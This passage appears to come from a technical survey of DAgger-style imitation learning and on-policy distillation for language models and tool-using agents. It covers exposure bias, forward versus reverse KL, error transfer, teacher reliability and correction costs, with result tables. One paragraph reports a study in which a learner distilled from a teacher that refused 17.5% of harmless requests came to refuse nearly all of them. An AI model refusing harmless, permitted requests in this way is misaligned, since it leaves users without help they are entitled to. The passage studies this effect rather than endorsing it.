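Many papers treat a falling intervention rate, the share of actions or time under human control, as a sign of progress. In Sirius, the rate fell from round to round. The number and length of takeovers also fell on the task for which Liu and colleagues reported them. They point out that these numbers also reflect how much the operator trusts the robot.

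Suppose a robot makes ten slips an hour and a new operator takes over at every one. After a week, the operator has noticed that the robot recovers from six of them without help, and now steps in for only the other four. Takeovers have fallen by 60% with no change in the policy. The share of time the operator spends helping can also fall because the robot gets slower, since ten seconds of help is 10% of a 100-second attempt but 5% of a 200-second one.

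Comparisons between systems have a similar problem. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA's rate had further to fall, because the system rewinds the robot after a failure and so needed more human help in the first round.

Testing the policy without human help avoids these problems. Liu and colleagues did this after every round, and success rose as intervention fell, so the Sirius policies did improve. The combined success rate of the person and robot was 100% throughout, so it would not have shown this improvement. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) reports the two rates separately.

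Some robots can't safely work without supervision, even for a test. For these robots, operators could watch recordings from the old and new policies in random order, without knowing which is which, and mark where they would have stepped in. If they mark the new recordings less often, the policy has probably improved. If they mark both equally but take over less often in daily work, the operators have probably become more tolerant.

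## Language models trained on their own text with a teacher's labels

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a rollout is a finished answer. The policy gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The model then either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, which is called *greedy* decoding.

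Ordinary language-model training is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict each next token of someone else's text from the true preceding ones. When it writes, it has to continue its own words, including any mistakes. Language researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and they disagree about how much harm it does. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 paper that doubts the importance of exposure bias and several others that blame it for poor text.

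### Scheduled sampling and its wrong targets

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015), an early remedy, trained an image-captioning network partly on its own words but without a teacher. At each position, a random draw decided whether the network received the true previous word or one it had generated. The share of true words, ε, started near 1 and fell during training, much like the teacher's share β in DAgger.

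The captions improved from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, and the system won a captioning contest in 2015. Feeding in random words instead of the network's own gave 29.2, so a small part of the gain came from training on noisy input. A network always fed its own words during training scored 11.2.

The weakness is that the target always comes from the original sentence. Suppose the sentence is "A man rides a horse" and the network writes "tall" instead of "man". The next target after "A tall" is still "rides", so the network learns to write "A tall rides". A teacher who read "A tall" would suggest "man".

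As Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved, unlimited data doesn't solve this. Suppose half the training texts are "heavy rain" and half are "strong wind". When the network chooses its own first word, that word has no connection with the target for the second, so "heavy" comes before "wind" half the time. The network that best fits these targets writes "wind" after "heavy" with probability

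(1 − ε) / 2

This is 25% when half of the previous words are true. At ε = 0 it is 50%, and the second word no longer depends on the first. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a network to learn which words are common at each position and to ignore what it has written. He suspected that the captions were good because training had stopped before it converged.

Bengio and colleagues instead attributed the score of 11.2 to a network's trouble learning the task from its own poor early text. Both effects could have contributed. *Professor Forcing* (2016) describes scheduled sampling as closely related to SEARN and DAgger, but it too states that the method doesn't reliably recover the true distribution. The original targets are safe to use only if the right answer doesn't depend on earlier output, as in the handwriting test from the 2011 DAgger paper.

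### Distillation on the learner's own text

*Knowledge distillation* trains a small model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one. In *on-policy distillation*, the small model writes the text and the large one labels it. Agarwal and colleagues' version repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and let the learner write an answer to each.
2. Run the teacher over the answers. A single pass gives its probability for every possible next token at every position.
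3. Measure the distance between the teacher's and the learner's probabilities at each position, and average over positions.
4. Adjust the learner's weights slightly to reduce this average, treating the text as fixed.
5. Discard the text and start again.

The teacher therefore responds to the learner's actual words. After "A tall" it might give "man" 40%, "woman" 30% and "building" 5%.

These labels contain more information than DAgger's, which give only a single action. The loop also trains on fresh text at every step instead of pooling all earlier rounds, so it isn't Follow-the-Leader, and that strategy's regret bound doesn't apply. It is closer to Sun and colleagues' version of AggreVaTe, which also discards its data.

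The teacher usually writes none of the text in this loop. Developers first train the learner on good answers, often written by the teacher, so that the teacher doesn't end up labelling nonsense. This serves the same purpose as having the teacher choose the actions in DAgger's first round.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual distances are two forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward KL = sum over tokens of teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability / learner's probability)

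reverse KL = sum over tokens of learner's probability × ln(learner's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose the text so far is "She plays the" and there are only three possible next tokens. The table compares two imperfect learners.

| | Teacher | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| piano | 0.495 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| violin | 0.495 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| cloud | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.31 | 1.59 |
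| Reverse KL from the teacher | 0 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for learner A, because B almost never writes "violin". Reverse KL is lower for learner B, because A writes "cloud" 30% of the time. B's text is less varied but nearly always makes sense. Both distances are zero only when the learner matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters if the learner is too small to do that or training stops too early.

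A cheaper method uses only the token that the learner actually wrote. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which names DAgger as an inspiration, each token gets the score

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(learner's probability)

and training makes tokens with high scores more likely. Averaged over the learner's choices, this score is minus the reverse KL. When learner B writes "piano", the score is ln(0.495/0.98) = −0.68. That makes "piano" less likely, but nothing in the score identifies "violin" as the missing alternative. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, treats this as a separate source of failure. The notes *On Policy Distillation* (2026) report another paper's finding that such scores are surprisingly brittle on long outputs.

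### Results and training costs

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and learners with 77 to 800 million, all from the T5 family of language models. The learners summarised news, translated English into German and solved school maths problems. Averaged over the learners, on-policy distillation improved the starting model by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did. In summarisation, the smallest learner did better with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than the older methods did with all the articles and their human summaries. Having the learner write its own text roughly doubled the computation needed to train on the maths problems.

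Later tests used much stronger models on harder problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways its developers continued training an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model that had already trained on text from larger teachers. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and the score is the average over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME problems solved at least once | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPU hours |
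|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text only | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | not given |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure leaves out training the larger teacher, so the saving applies only when a suitable teacher already exists. The report also argues that distillation expands the range of problems the learner can solve, but the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% amounts to one problem out of 30.

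In a similar test, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with teacher-written text alone would take 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write the answers. Both ratios depend on extrapolating a trend well beyond the data.

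In another experiment, the teacher was a copy of the learner that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation brought the learner to the teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. But the teacher had to learn the behavior through reinforcement learning before the learner could copy it.

Distillation can also restore lost skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chats, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

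Generating rollouts takes more time than labeling them here, the reverse of what happens with human teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one 4B teacher and 1,043 seconds with three models supplying labels, one of them an 8B. Generating the learner's text took most of the time in both cases.

### Disagreements that don't matter

A teacher's probabilities measure how likely the teacher is to write a token, not whether the token is right. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The learner treats it as arithmetic, ignores the fact that ice melts and gets the wrong answer. The tokens that begin the faulty reasoning get low scores, but the wrong answer doesn't, because it follows from the text before it. DAgger's labels have the same weakness after a car has gone over a cliff, because they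 also depend only on the state the learner has already reached.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured how often the teacher's influence leads towards correct answers. They let Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters continue from many points in their answers, and recorded how often each next token led to success. The ideal change to a token's raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability, is then proportional to

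learner's probability × (success rate after this token − average success rate)

Suppose the learner is equally likely to write "add" or "multiply", and "add" leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and "multiply" 20%. The ideal changes are +0.15 for "add" and −0.15 for "multiply". The *alignment score* compares the direction of these changes with the direction of the changes distillation would make. In this example, it is +1 if the teacher prefers "add" and −1 if it prefers "multiply".

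On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the average alignment was only about 0.03 for both learners. If every choice were between two tokens, the teacher would have pushed the right way about 51% of the time. Many disagreements were about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". The teacher helped more when the learner's answer was wrong. For the larger learner, alignment averaged 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones.

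The best teacher also varied by learner and task. On BoolQ, the smaller learner's best teacher was a copy of itself given a correct solution, with an alignment of 0.047, compared with 0.016 to 0.018 for larger teachers. The larger learner's best teacher was Qwen3-8B, at 0.053. These rankings are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Giving the copy a wrong solution as well lowered alignment on the simpler tasks but produced the best scores on the two harder of the four AIME problems.

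Armandpour and colleagues suggest giving failed answers more weight and choosing the teacher separately for each task, but they didn't train any models this way. Even a small average alignment could add up to a large improvement over many steps.

### Errors and skills the learner rarely produces

A learner may copy its teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training teachers from four model families to end an eight-item list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. The learners almost never made this error at first. After 42 steps of distillation on their own text, forward KL had raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05 points.

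The difference comes from how much each distance changes a rare choice. Let p be the learner's probability of ending the list early and q the teacher's. For a choice between two options, one update changes the learner's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to

2(q − p) for forward KL, and 2p(1 − p) × (teacher's log-odds − learner's log-odds) for reverse KL

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, these are about 0.4 and 0.008. Reverse KL barely affects a choice that the learner hardly ever makes. To check this, Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL update at this one decision to the size of the forward-KL update. The learner then adopted the error in both of the model pairs tested.

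Reverse KL sometimes only delays the problem. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 for 210 steps, it picked up the teacher's error in three of eight runs. A Qwen3 learner that already made the error in 0.11% of its outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Greedy decoding can hide the error, because ending the list correctly is still the most likely choice even when the error occurs 20% of the time. They therefore recommend checking randomly sampled outputs as well.

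The same property makes reverse KL slow to teach new skills. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) tested learners on code that used programming interfaces published after the learner's release. Training with forward KL, or with a mixture of forward and reverse KL, transferred the teacher's knowledge of these interfaces, but reverse KL alone worked poorly. When a learner was already fairly good at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, so Strauss and colleagues recommend choosing the distance according to what the learner already knows.

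They also studied a version of distillation that scores whole answers. The usual version treats the learner's text as fixed during each update, as DAgger does with visited states. The whole-answer version also accounts for how each token affects later disagreement with the teacher. With a Qwen3-8B teacher that refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, the Qwen3-1.7B learner ended up refusing nearly all of them.

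This can happen because refusals are predictable. Strauss and colleagues prove that the whole-answer method in effect multiplies the teacher's probability for each option by e^(−D), where D is the reverse KL between the two models over the rest of the answer. If the models agree completely on how a refusal continues (D = 0) but D is 5 for a helpful answer, the weights are 0.175 for refusing and 0.825 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.006 for helping, so the learner's target is to refuse 97% of the time. Scoring each token separately avoided this problem.

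### Learners that don't catch up

A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better learner. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures to low *coverage*, the probability the learner gives to the tokens that make up 90% of the teacher's choices. Learner A in the piano example has a coverage of 0.70. When a 1.5B teacher taught the model it had been trained from, the learner had high coverage and learned well. With the same teacher, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had low coverage, and in some states it moved even further from the teacher.

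The worst mismatch involved the token that ends an answer. In one batch, the learner ended its text where the teacher would almost never have, and that token received a score of −22.5. Tokens share the model's weights, so an update at one position also changes the others. This single token accounted for 32% of such side effects among 200 positions. Training discouraged the learner from stopping but didn't teach it how the teacher would stop, and its answers became long and repetitive.

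Agreement with the teacher still stayed high, probably because both models give a high probability to another repetition once a sentence has repeated several times. A teacher that continues the repetition reinforces it, whereas the planner's labels showed Mario how to get free when he got stuck.

Zhang and colleagues recommend training on good answers first, then using forward KL wherever coverage is low or the learner greatly underestimates the probability of the teacher's preferred tokens. Across three sizes of Qwen3, this improved average accuracy over the sampled-token method by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

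Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, are concerned with poor text early in training. Their learner sometimes stopped a maths answer after one sentence, or calculated how much grass seed was left over and got a negative area. They argue that the teacher's probabilities are unreliable after such text. Their method, Veto, replaces the teacher's probabilities with a compromise:

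target ∝ teacher's probability × (learner's probability)^β

where β falls to zero during training. Suppose there are two tokens, and the teacher gives the first 60% while the learner gives it 0.1%. With β = 0.5, the target for that token is 4.5%, so the learner doesn't have to change its mind all at once.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who strengthen learning on the same tokens where Veto weakens it. The conflict arises partly because Zhang and colleagues started from reverse KL, whose updates on these tokens were too weak. Jang and colleagues report that forward KL produces gradients above 10 million on these tokens. But the gradient with respect to each token's raw score is the learner's probability minus the teacher's, which can't exceed 1 in size. They must therefore have measured something else, perhaps the gradient with respect to the probability itself. Veto may still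 help by keeping the learner from fitting bad labels too early.

### How much comes from the learner's own text

Agarwal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training on the learner's own text helps, because they varied the text and the distance measure separately. On summaries with greedy decoding, training on at least some of the learner's own text clearly beat training on fixed text, and the choice of distance measure made little difference. With random sampling, that choice mattered more, and forward KL did poorly. On maths problems, accuracy generally rose with the learner's share of the training text once that share passed 25%. The outputs were short, at most 64 tokens for summaries and 320 for maths.

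The balance is different in Jang and colleagues' results:

| Training | Maths problems solved | Programs correct at first attempt | Dialogue summaries preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, teacher's probabilities | 33.4% | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Learner's text, teacher's probabilities | 35.1% | 22.9% | 54.3% |
| Learner's text, Veto | 39.9% | 29.0% | 56.5% |

Switching to the learner's own text raised scores by 1.7 points in maths, lowered them by 3.9 in programming and made no difference to summaries. Changing the target then added 4.8, 6.1 and 2.2 points respectively. *ErrOPD* shows an even stronger effect of the loss. Both distances were used on the learner's own text, but only forward KL passed on the error. Training on the teacher's text also passed it on.

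Neither AIME result separates the two effects. Qwen3's developers compared distillation with reinforcement learning, not with the same amount of further training on teachers' text. Thinking Machines Lab's trend line allows a rough estimate. On that line, going from 400,000 to 2 million teacher-written answers would add 10 points. Distillation used about 77,000 prompts with four answers each, and adding the same number of teacher-written answers (308,000) would add about 3.5 points. The other 6.5 points of distillation's gain could come from the learner's own text, the more detailed labels or the change of teacher, since a different model wrote the original answers.

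The learner needs good labels as well as its own text. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned it on its own answers. Training on the learner's own text seems to help most when the learner already gives a reasonable probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. Otherwise, whether it learns anything from the labels depends largely on the loss function and its earlier training.

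## Language-model agents corrected over many turns

The models in those tests wrote only one answer, but a language-model *agent* works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to read a file or run a test, and the tool's output becomes part of its next input. One turn counts as one action here, even if it contains hundreds of tokens, and the horizon T is the number of turns.

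If a coding agent edits the wrong function in turn 5, the file stays changed, so the tests in turn 9 may fail for a new reason and the agent may spend ten more turns on that failure. The state therefore includes the files as well as everything the model has read and written. A teacher can label such a state from the transcript, but it can continue the work only if the files are in the same condition. The label can't undo the edit. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) has the teacher check each turn before any tool runs, because otherwise a bad call has already run by the time the teacher's signal arrives.

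Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how learners drift from their teacher while fixing software bugs, which can take up to 80 turns. They converted the history at each turn into a vector and compared the learners' vectors with the teacher's. Although the learners had trained on the teacher's demonstrations, the distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Some of this distance may come from harmless differences, such as reading the same files in a different order.

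### Teacher and learner share the turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applied DAgger to language-model agents that fix software issues over many turns. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. The learners trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests. As in the original loop, a random draw decides whether the environment executes the learner's action or the teacher's, here once per turn, and the teacher labels every turn. After each batch of 512 tasks, the learner trains on the runs that ended in a valid patch, whether or not the patch was correct.

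In one variant, the learner controls the first part of the run, up to 40 turns, and the teacher finishes it. The paper calls this variant AggreVaTe-style because of the handover, but its labels are still actions rather than costs.

The teacher's share β was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. Even then, the learner had only about a 1% chance of controlling any particular five turns in a row. The 2011 guarantee requires the teacher's average share to go to zero, so it doesn't cover this schedule. The loop also trains on each new batch in turn instead of refitting to all the data.

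The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified is a separate set of software issues, of which the paper used 466.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym held-out | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym held-out | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
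| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| DAgger, teacher finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

With two small models, turn-by-turn DAgger beat the best other method on SWE-bench Verified by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 tasks. Both models still score far below the strongest agents. The paper lists two systems with 32 billion parameters at 34.4% and 36.6%.

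Much of the improvement over the untrained 4B model came from learning to submit a patch at all. The untrained model submitted one in 52% of tasks, and about 21% of those patches were correct. After cloning, it submitted in 98% of tasks, but the share of correct patches rose only to 23%. After DAgger, it also submitted in 98% of tasks, and 28% of the patches were correct.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training states. Cloning used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while DAgger also kept runs with wrong patches. On-policy distillation used a different loss.

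The paper measured drift more directly by running the 4B learner on 100 tasks and computing the reverse KL between learner and teacher on the histories the learner produced. This resembles the quantity in DAgger's guarantee, the learner's error on its own states. With cloning, the KL fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With both kinds of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 training samples, probably because the early rollouts were poor.

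The evidence on stability is weaker. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, DAgger reached 20% after 3,000 samples, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation, and later reached 26%. Cloning peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, a difference of one task. The paper also reports that, among runs that ended without a submission, fewer got stuck in loops after DAgger than after on-policy distillation, but there were only about ten and seven such runs, respectively, too few to compare.

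### Letting the teacher finish

Lauffer and colleagues had earlier used a single handover from the learner to the teacher. The learner works for a random number of turns, up to 30, and the teacher then continues in the same environment without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the learner searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it. The teacher found it, then wrote and tested a patch.

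It is easier to test a finished run than a single labelled turn. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs that passed and trained only on the teacher's turns. The disadvantage is that the states after the handover depend more and more on the teacher's actions. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee no longer applies.

| Training data for a 32B learner | SWE-bench Verified |
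|---|---|
| None added | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 demonstrations and 961 handover runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 demonstrations and 961 handover runs | 40.0% |
| The same, also training on the learner's turns | 31.8% |
| The same as the 40.0% row, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |

Handover runs helped more than additional demonstrations, but only with careful filtering. Training the model to copy the learner's turns removed nearly all the gain, even though every run had ended by passing the tests. Fewer than 4% of the runs were repetitive, mostly because a model kept reading the same files in small pieces, but leaving them in the training data lowered the score by 3.6 points.

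In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a single handover between learner and teacher in each run did worse than mixing their turns, by 2.8 points for the smaller learner and 2.5 for the larger. This may be because the learner keeps influencing a mixed run until the end, so the late labels also cover situations caused by its mistakes.

*DTDD* (2026) hands control from the learner to the teacher when the two models disagree strongly. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the teacher's takeovers fell from 90% to almost none during training. DTDD's best score was 81.3%, compared with 76.5% for on-policy distillation. Both scores come from the best checkpoints of one training run, and choosing the best checkpoint tends to inflate scores.

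### Is the teacher lost in the learner's worst states?

DAgger assumes that the teacher knows what to do wherever the learner ends up. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, doubt this for long tasks. They compare the training loss with an ideal loss, measured on the learner's own histories with perfect advice, and show that the two differ by at most

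sum over turns of [2B × (distance between the learner's histories and the training histories) + (average error from imperfect advice on the training histories)]

where B is the largest possible loss. Training on the learner's histories makes the first term zero, but the second may grow if the teacher has never seen such histories.

Their method therefore replays recorded runs of the teacher. The learner writes a single turn at some point in the recording, the teacher scores it, and no tools are run. Early turns get more weight because the longer the recorded history, the less likely the learner would have produced it itself. The method matched ordinary on-policy distillation on search tasks and beat it on maths tasks with a much stronger teacher. But the teacher wrote all the replayed histories, so these results don't measure how reliable the teacher would be on histories the learner wrote.

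Zhao and Yu (2026) tested that directly in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*. An untrained 4B learner attempted tasks in ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). In each run, Zhao and Yu found the turn where the learner's reasoning departed most from what a 9B teacher would have written. They then restored the environment to that turn and had the teacher play from there to the end eight times. The table covers states from turn five onwards.

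| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's success from these states | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
| Teacher's success from the same states | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| States the learner lost but the teacher won at least once | 45.2% | 14.4% | 51.7% |

The teacher recovered from about half of the lost states in two of the environments, though the last row favors the teacher because it had eight attempts and the learner had one. In WebShop the teacher still failed nine times out of ten, but it did better than the learner.

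A learner trained on this teacher's token scores still ran out of turns in about a third of its ALFWorld and ScienceWorld test runs and more than half of its WebShop runs. Zhao and Yu attribute this to the scores. Looking in one more drawer is reasonable at any single turn, so the teacher gives it a fairly high probability, but a learner that does this every turn never finishes. AggreVaTe's cost labels had a similar weakness in the two-door example, where they favoured waiting.

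To check this explanation, they showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers and had it score the learner's text again. The probability it gave to hedging words such as "maybe" fell by 8% to 13%, and to searching words by 6% to 17%, compared with 4% to 5% for other words in the learner's reasoning. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give these scores without seeing the takeover, and used the copy for ordinary on-policy distillation.

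| Training of the 4B learner | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Original teacher's scores | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Retrained teacher's scores | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

The new learner ran out of turns about half as often. The same procedure also worked without a larger teacher. When the 4B model served as its own teacher, it scored 72.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 49.9% without the retraining.

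These results weaken the claim that compounding error leads the learner into states where the teacher is unreliable. The teacher could often still finish the task from those states, but the learner couldn't learn how from the teacher's token scores. Better labels would then help more than keeping the learner away from those states, which would discard useful training data.

DAgger's labels might avoid the problem, because the teacher writes its own next action, which can be to stop searching. Zhao and Yu didn't test this. The closest method they tried, Guided-OPD, has the teacher take some of the turns and trains on its output, but still scores the learner's own turns token by token. It reached 61.6% on ALFWorld, below ordinary on-policy distillation.

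Other measurements suggest that the teacher's help does weaken after a mistake. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability a 30B teacher gave to a 4B learner's text in retail customer-service tasks. The probability barely changed with the number of turns, but it fell after the learner's first wrong action and stayed lower. The drop was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, and could simply mean that the teacher was correctly giving poor text a low probability. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher continued partly written answers. Its accuracy fell as it was given more of a wrong answer, but held steady or improved with more of a right one. These findings don't contradict the takeover experiment, because a teacher can be less accurate after a wrong start and still do better than the learner.

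### Who starts the action

The teacher may be more reliable at the start of a turn than halfway through one. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) distinguishes which model produces the history from which model writes the current action, and either model can do either. Each token in the action becomes context for the later ones. DAgger corresponds to the learner producing the history and the teacher writing the action, while in on-policy distillation the learner writes both.

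The teacher was a frozen copy of the learner that was given written advice about the task. All four combinations used the teacher's token probabilities as targets, so only the source of the text differed. The table shows success rates in per cent for Qwen3-8B. ToolQA requires looking up answers with tools, and OfficeBench consists of office tasks.

| History | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
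|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Learner | Teacher | 81.1 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Teacher | Learner | 79.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Learner | Learner | 74.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 58.9 |

Across three models and four environments, the DAgger-like combination of learner histories and teacher-written actions was best in 10 of 12 cases, and using the learner's text for both histories and actions was worst in all 12. When the teacher wrote the actions, switching to the learner's histories changed success by −0.6 to 3.9 points. On the learner's histories, having the teacher write the actions raised success by 3.6 to 14.4 points. Some of DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation in software tasks could therefore come from having the teacher write the labels from scratch.

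More than 80% of the learner's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with under 20% of the teacher's, so the teacher had far more to correct in the learner's. But it corrected less well when it had to continue an action the learner had begun. For Qwen3-8B, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56% when the teacher continued from the learner's reasoning and half of its tool call. This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since Zhao and Yu's takeovers always began at the start of a turn.

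When Gao and colleagues restarted trained Qwen3-14B learners from the same faulty histories, the one trained with the DAgger-like combination recovered most often. An equal mixture of all four combinations scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher in ordinary tests. The mixture worked better still when it used more of the teacher's text early in training and more of the learner's later, much like DAgger's falling β. A teacher that is the same model as the learner may be unusually easy to copy, so the results could differ for a larger teacher.

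*CarryOn* (2026) keeps closer to the original algorithm by labeling failed runs as well as successful ones and accumulating data over rounds. Its 9B learner completed 79 of 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps, but that score also depends on the paper's method for choosing what to keep in context.

### What the corrections cost

The table compares the work needed for one run of 40 turns.

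| Method | Teacher's work | New environment runs | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | writes 40 turns | once, by the teacher | text |
| DAgger, labels at every turn | writes 40 turns | every round | text |
| Teacher finishes from turn 21 | writes 20 turns | every round | text |
| Teacher continues for three turns | writes 3 turns | every round | text |
| On-policy distillation | scores 40 turns | every update | token probabilities |
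| Replayed teacher runs | scores the selected turns | none during training | token probabilities |

The last column can determine which method to use, because developers of closed models often don't provide token probabilities. Methods that need only text from the teacher still work with these models.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) counted the full cost of the teacher's work, including runs that were later thrown away. It trained learners on demonstrations, let the teacher continue from random points in their rollouts, and retrained them on both kinds of data. On command-line tasks, three-turn continuations beat the best result from demonstrations alone by 5.4 points and cost 83% less. On questions that require several searches, two-turn continuations gained 0.5 points at 20% lower cost. On ALFWorld, full continuations gained 1.1 points at 5% lower cost, though the gain could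 be chance.

Collecting a single teacher turn from a rollout is poor value because the teacher first has to read the whole history. Suppose the history has 20,000 tokens, and each turn adds 500 tokens from the teacher and 500 from a tool. Output costs about five times as much as new input, and input that the provider has recently processed costs about a tenth as much. If one new input token costs one unit, the first turn costs 20,000 for the history and 2,500 for output, or 22,500 in total. The next costs 2,000 for rereading the history, 1,000 for the tokens added since and 2,500 for output, or 5,500. Three consecutive turns cost about 33,600, while three single turns from different rollouts cost 67,500. DAgger's labels should be cheaper for the same reason when they all come from one rollout, since each history extends the previous one.

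On the command-line tasks, three turns also scored 7.8 points higher than one and cost 11% more. Finishing every run cost even more and gave no clear further gain there. Calling the teacher only after the learner has failed also saves money. It cut the teacher's cost by 30% on the search questions and 42% on ALFWorld, but it requires an automatic test of success.

In a separate ALFWorld test, three-turn continuations used 0.67 GPU-hours in total and reached 77.2% on unfamiliar households. On-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% during a 9.9-GPU-hour run. All these results come from a single round of corrections, so they don't show how the value of a teacher's turn changes as the learner improves.

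Running the environment can take longer than querying the teacher. Liao and colleagues use replay to avoid environment runs during training, which made each rollout at least four times as fast. Gui and colleagues keep the live environment but stop a run once the teacher's probabilities have fallen too far, and later restart from the good part of that run. On the retail tasks, this reached the same performance as full on-policy distillation 3.7 times as fast.

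Zhao and Yu's retrained teacher is among the more resource-intensive methods, with up to 19,200 takeover runs before distillation begins. It also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy with a text game or a copy of a code repository, but not possible after an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.
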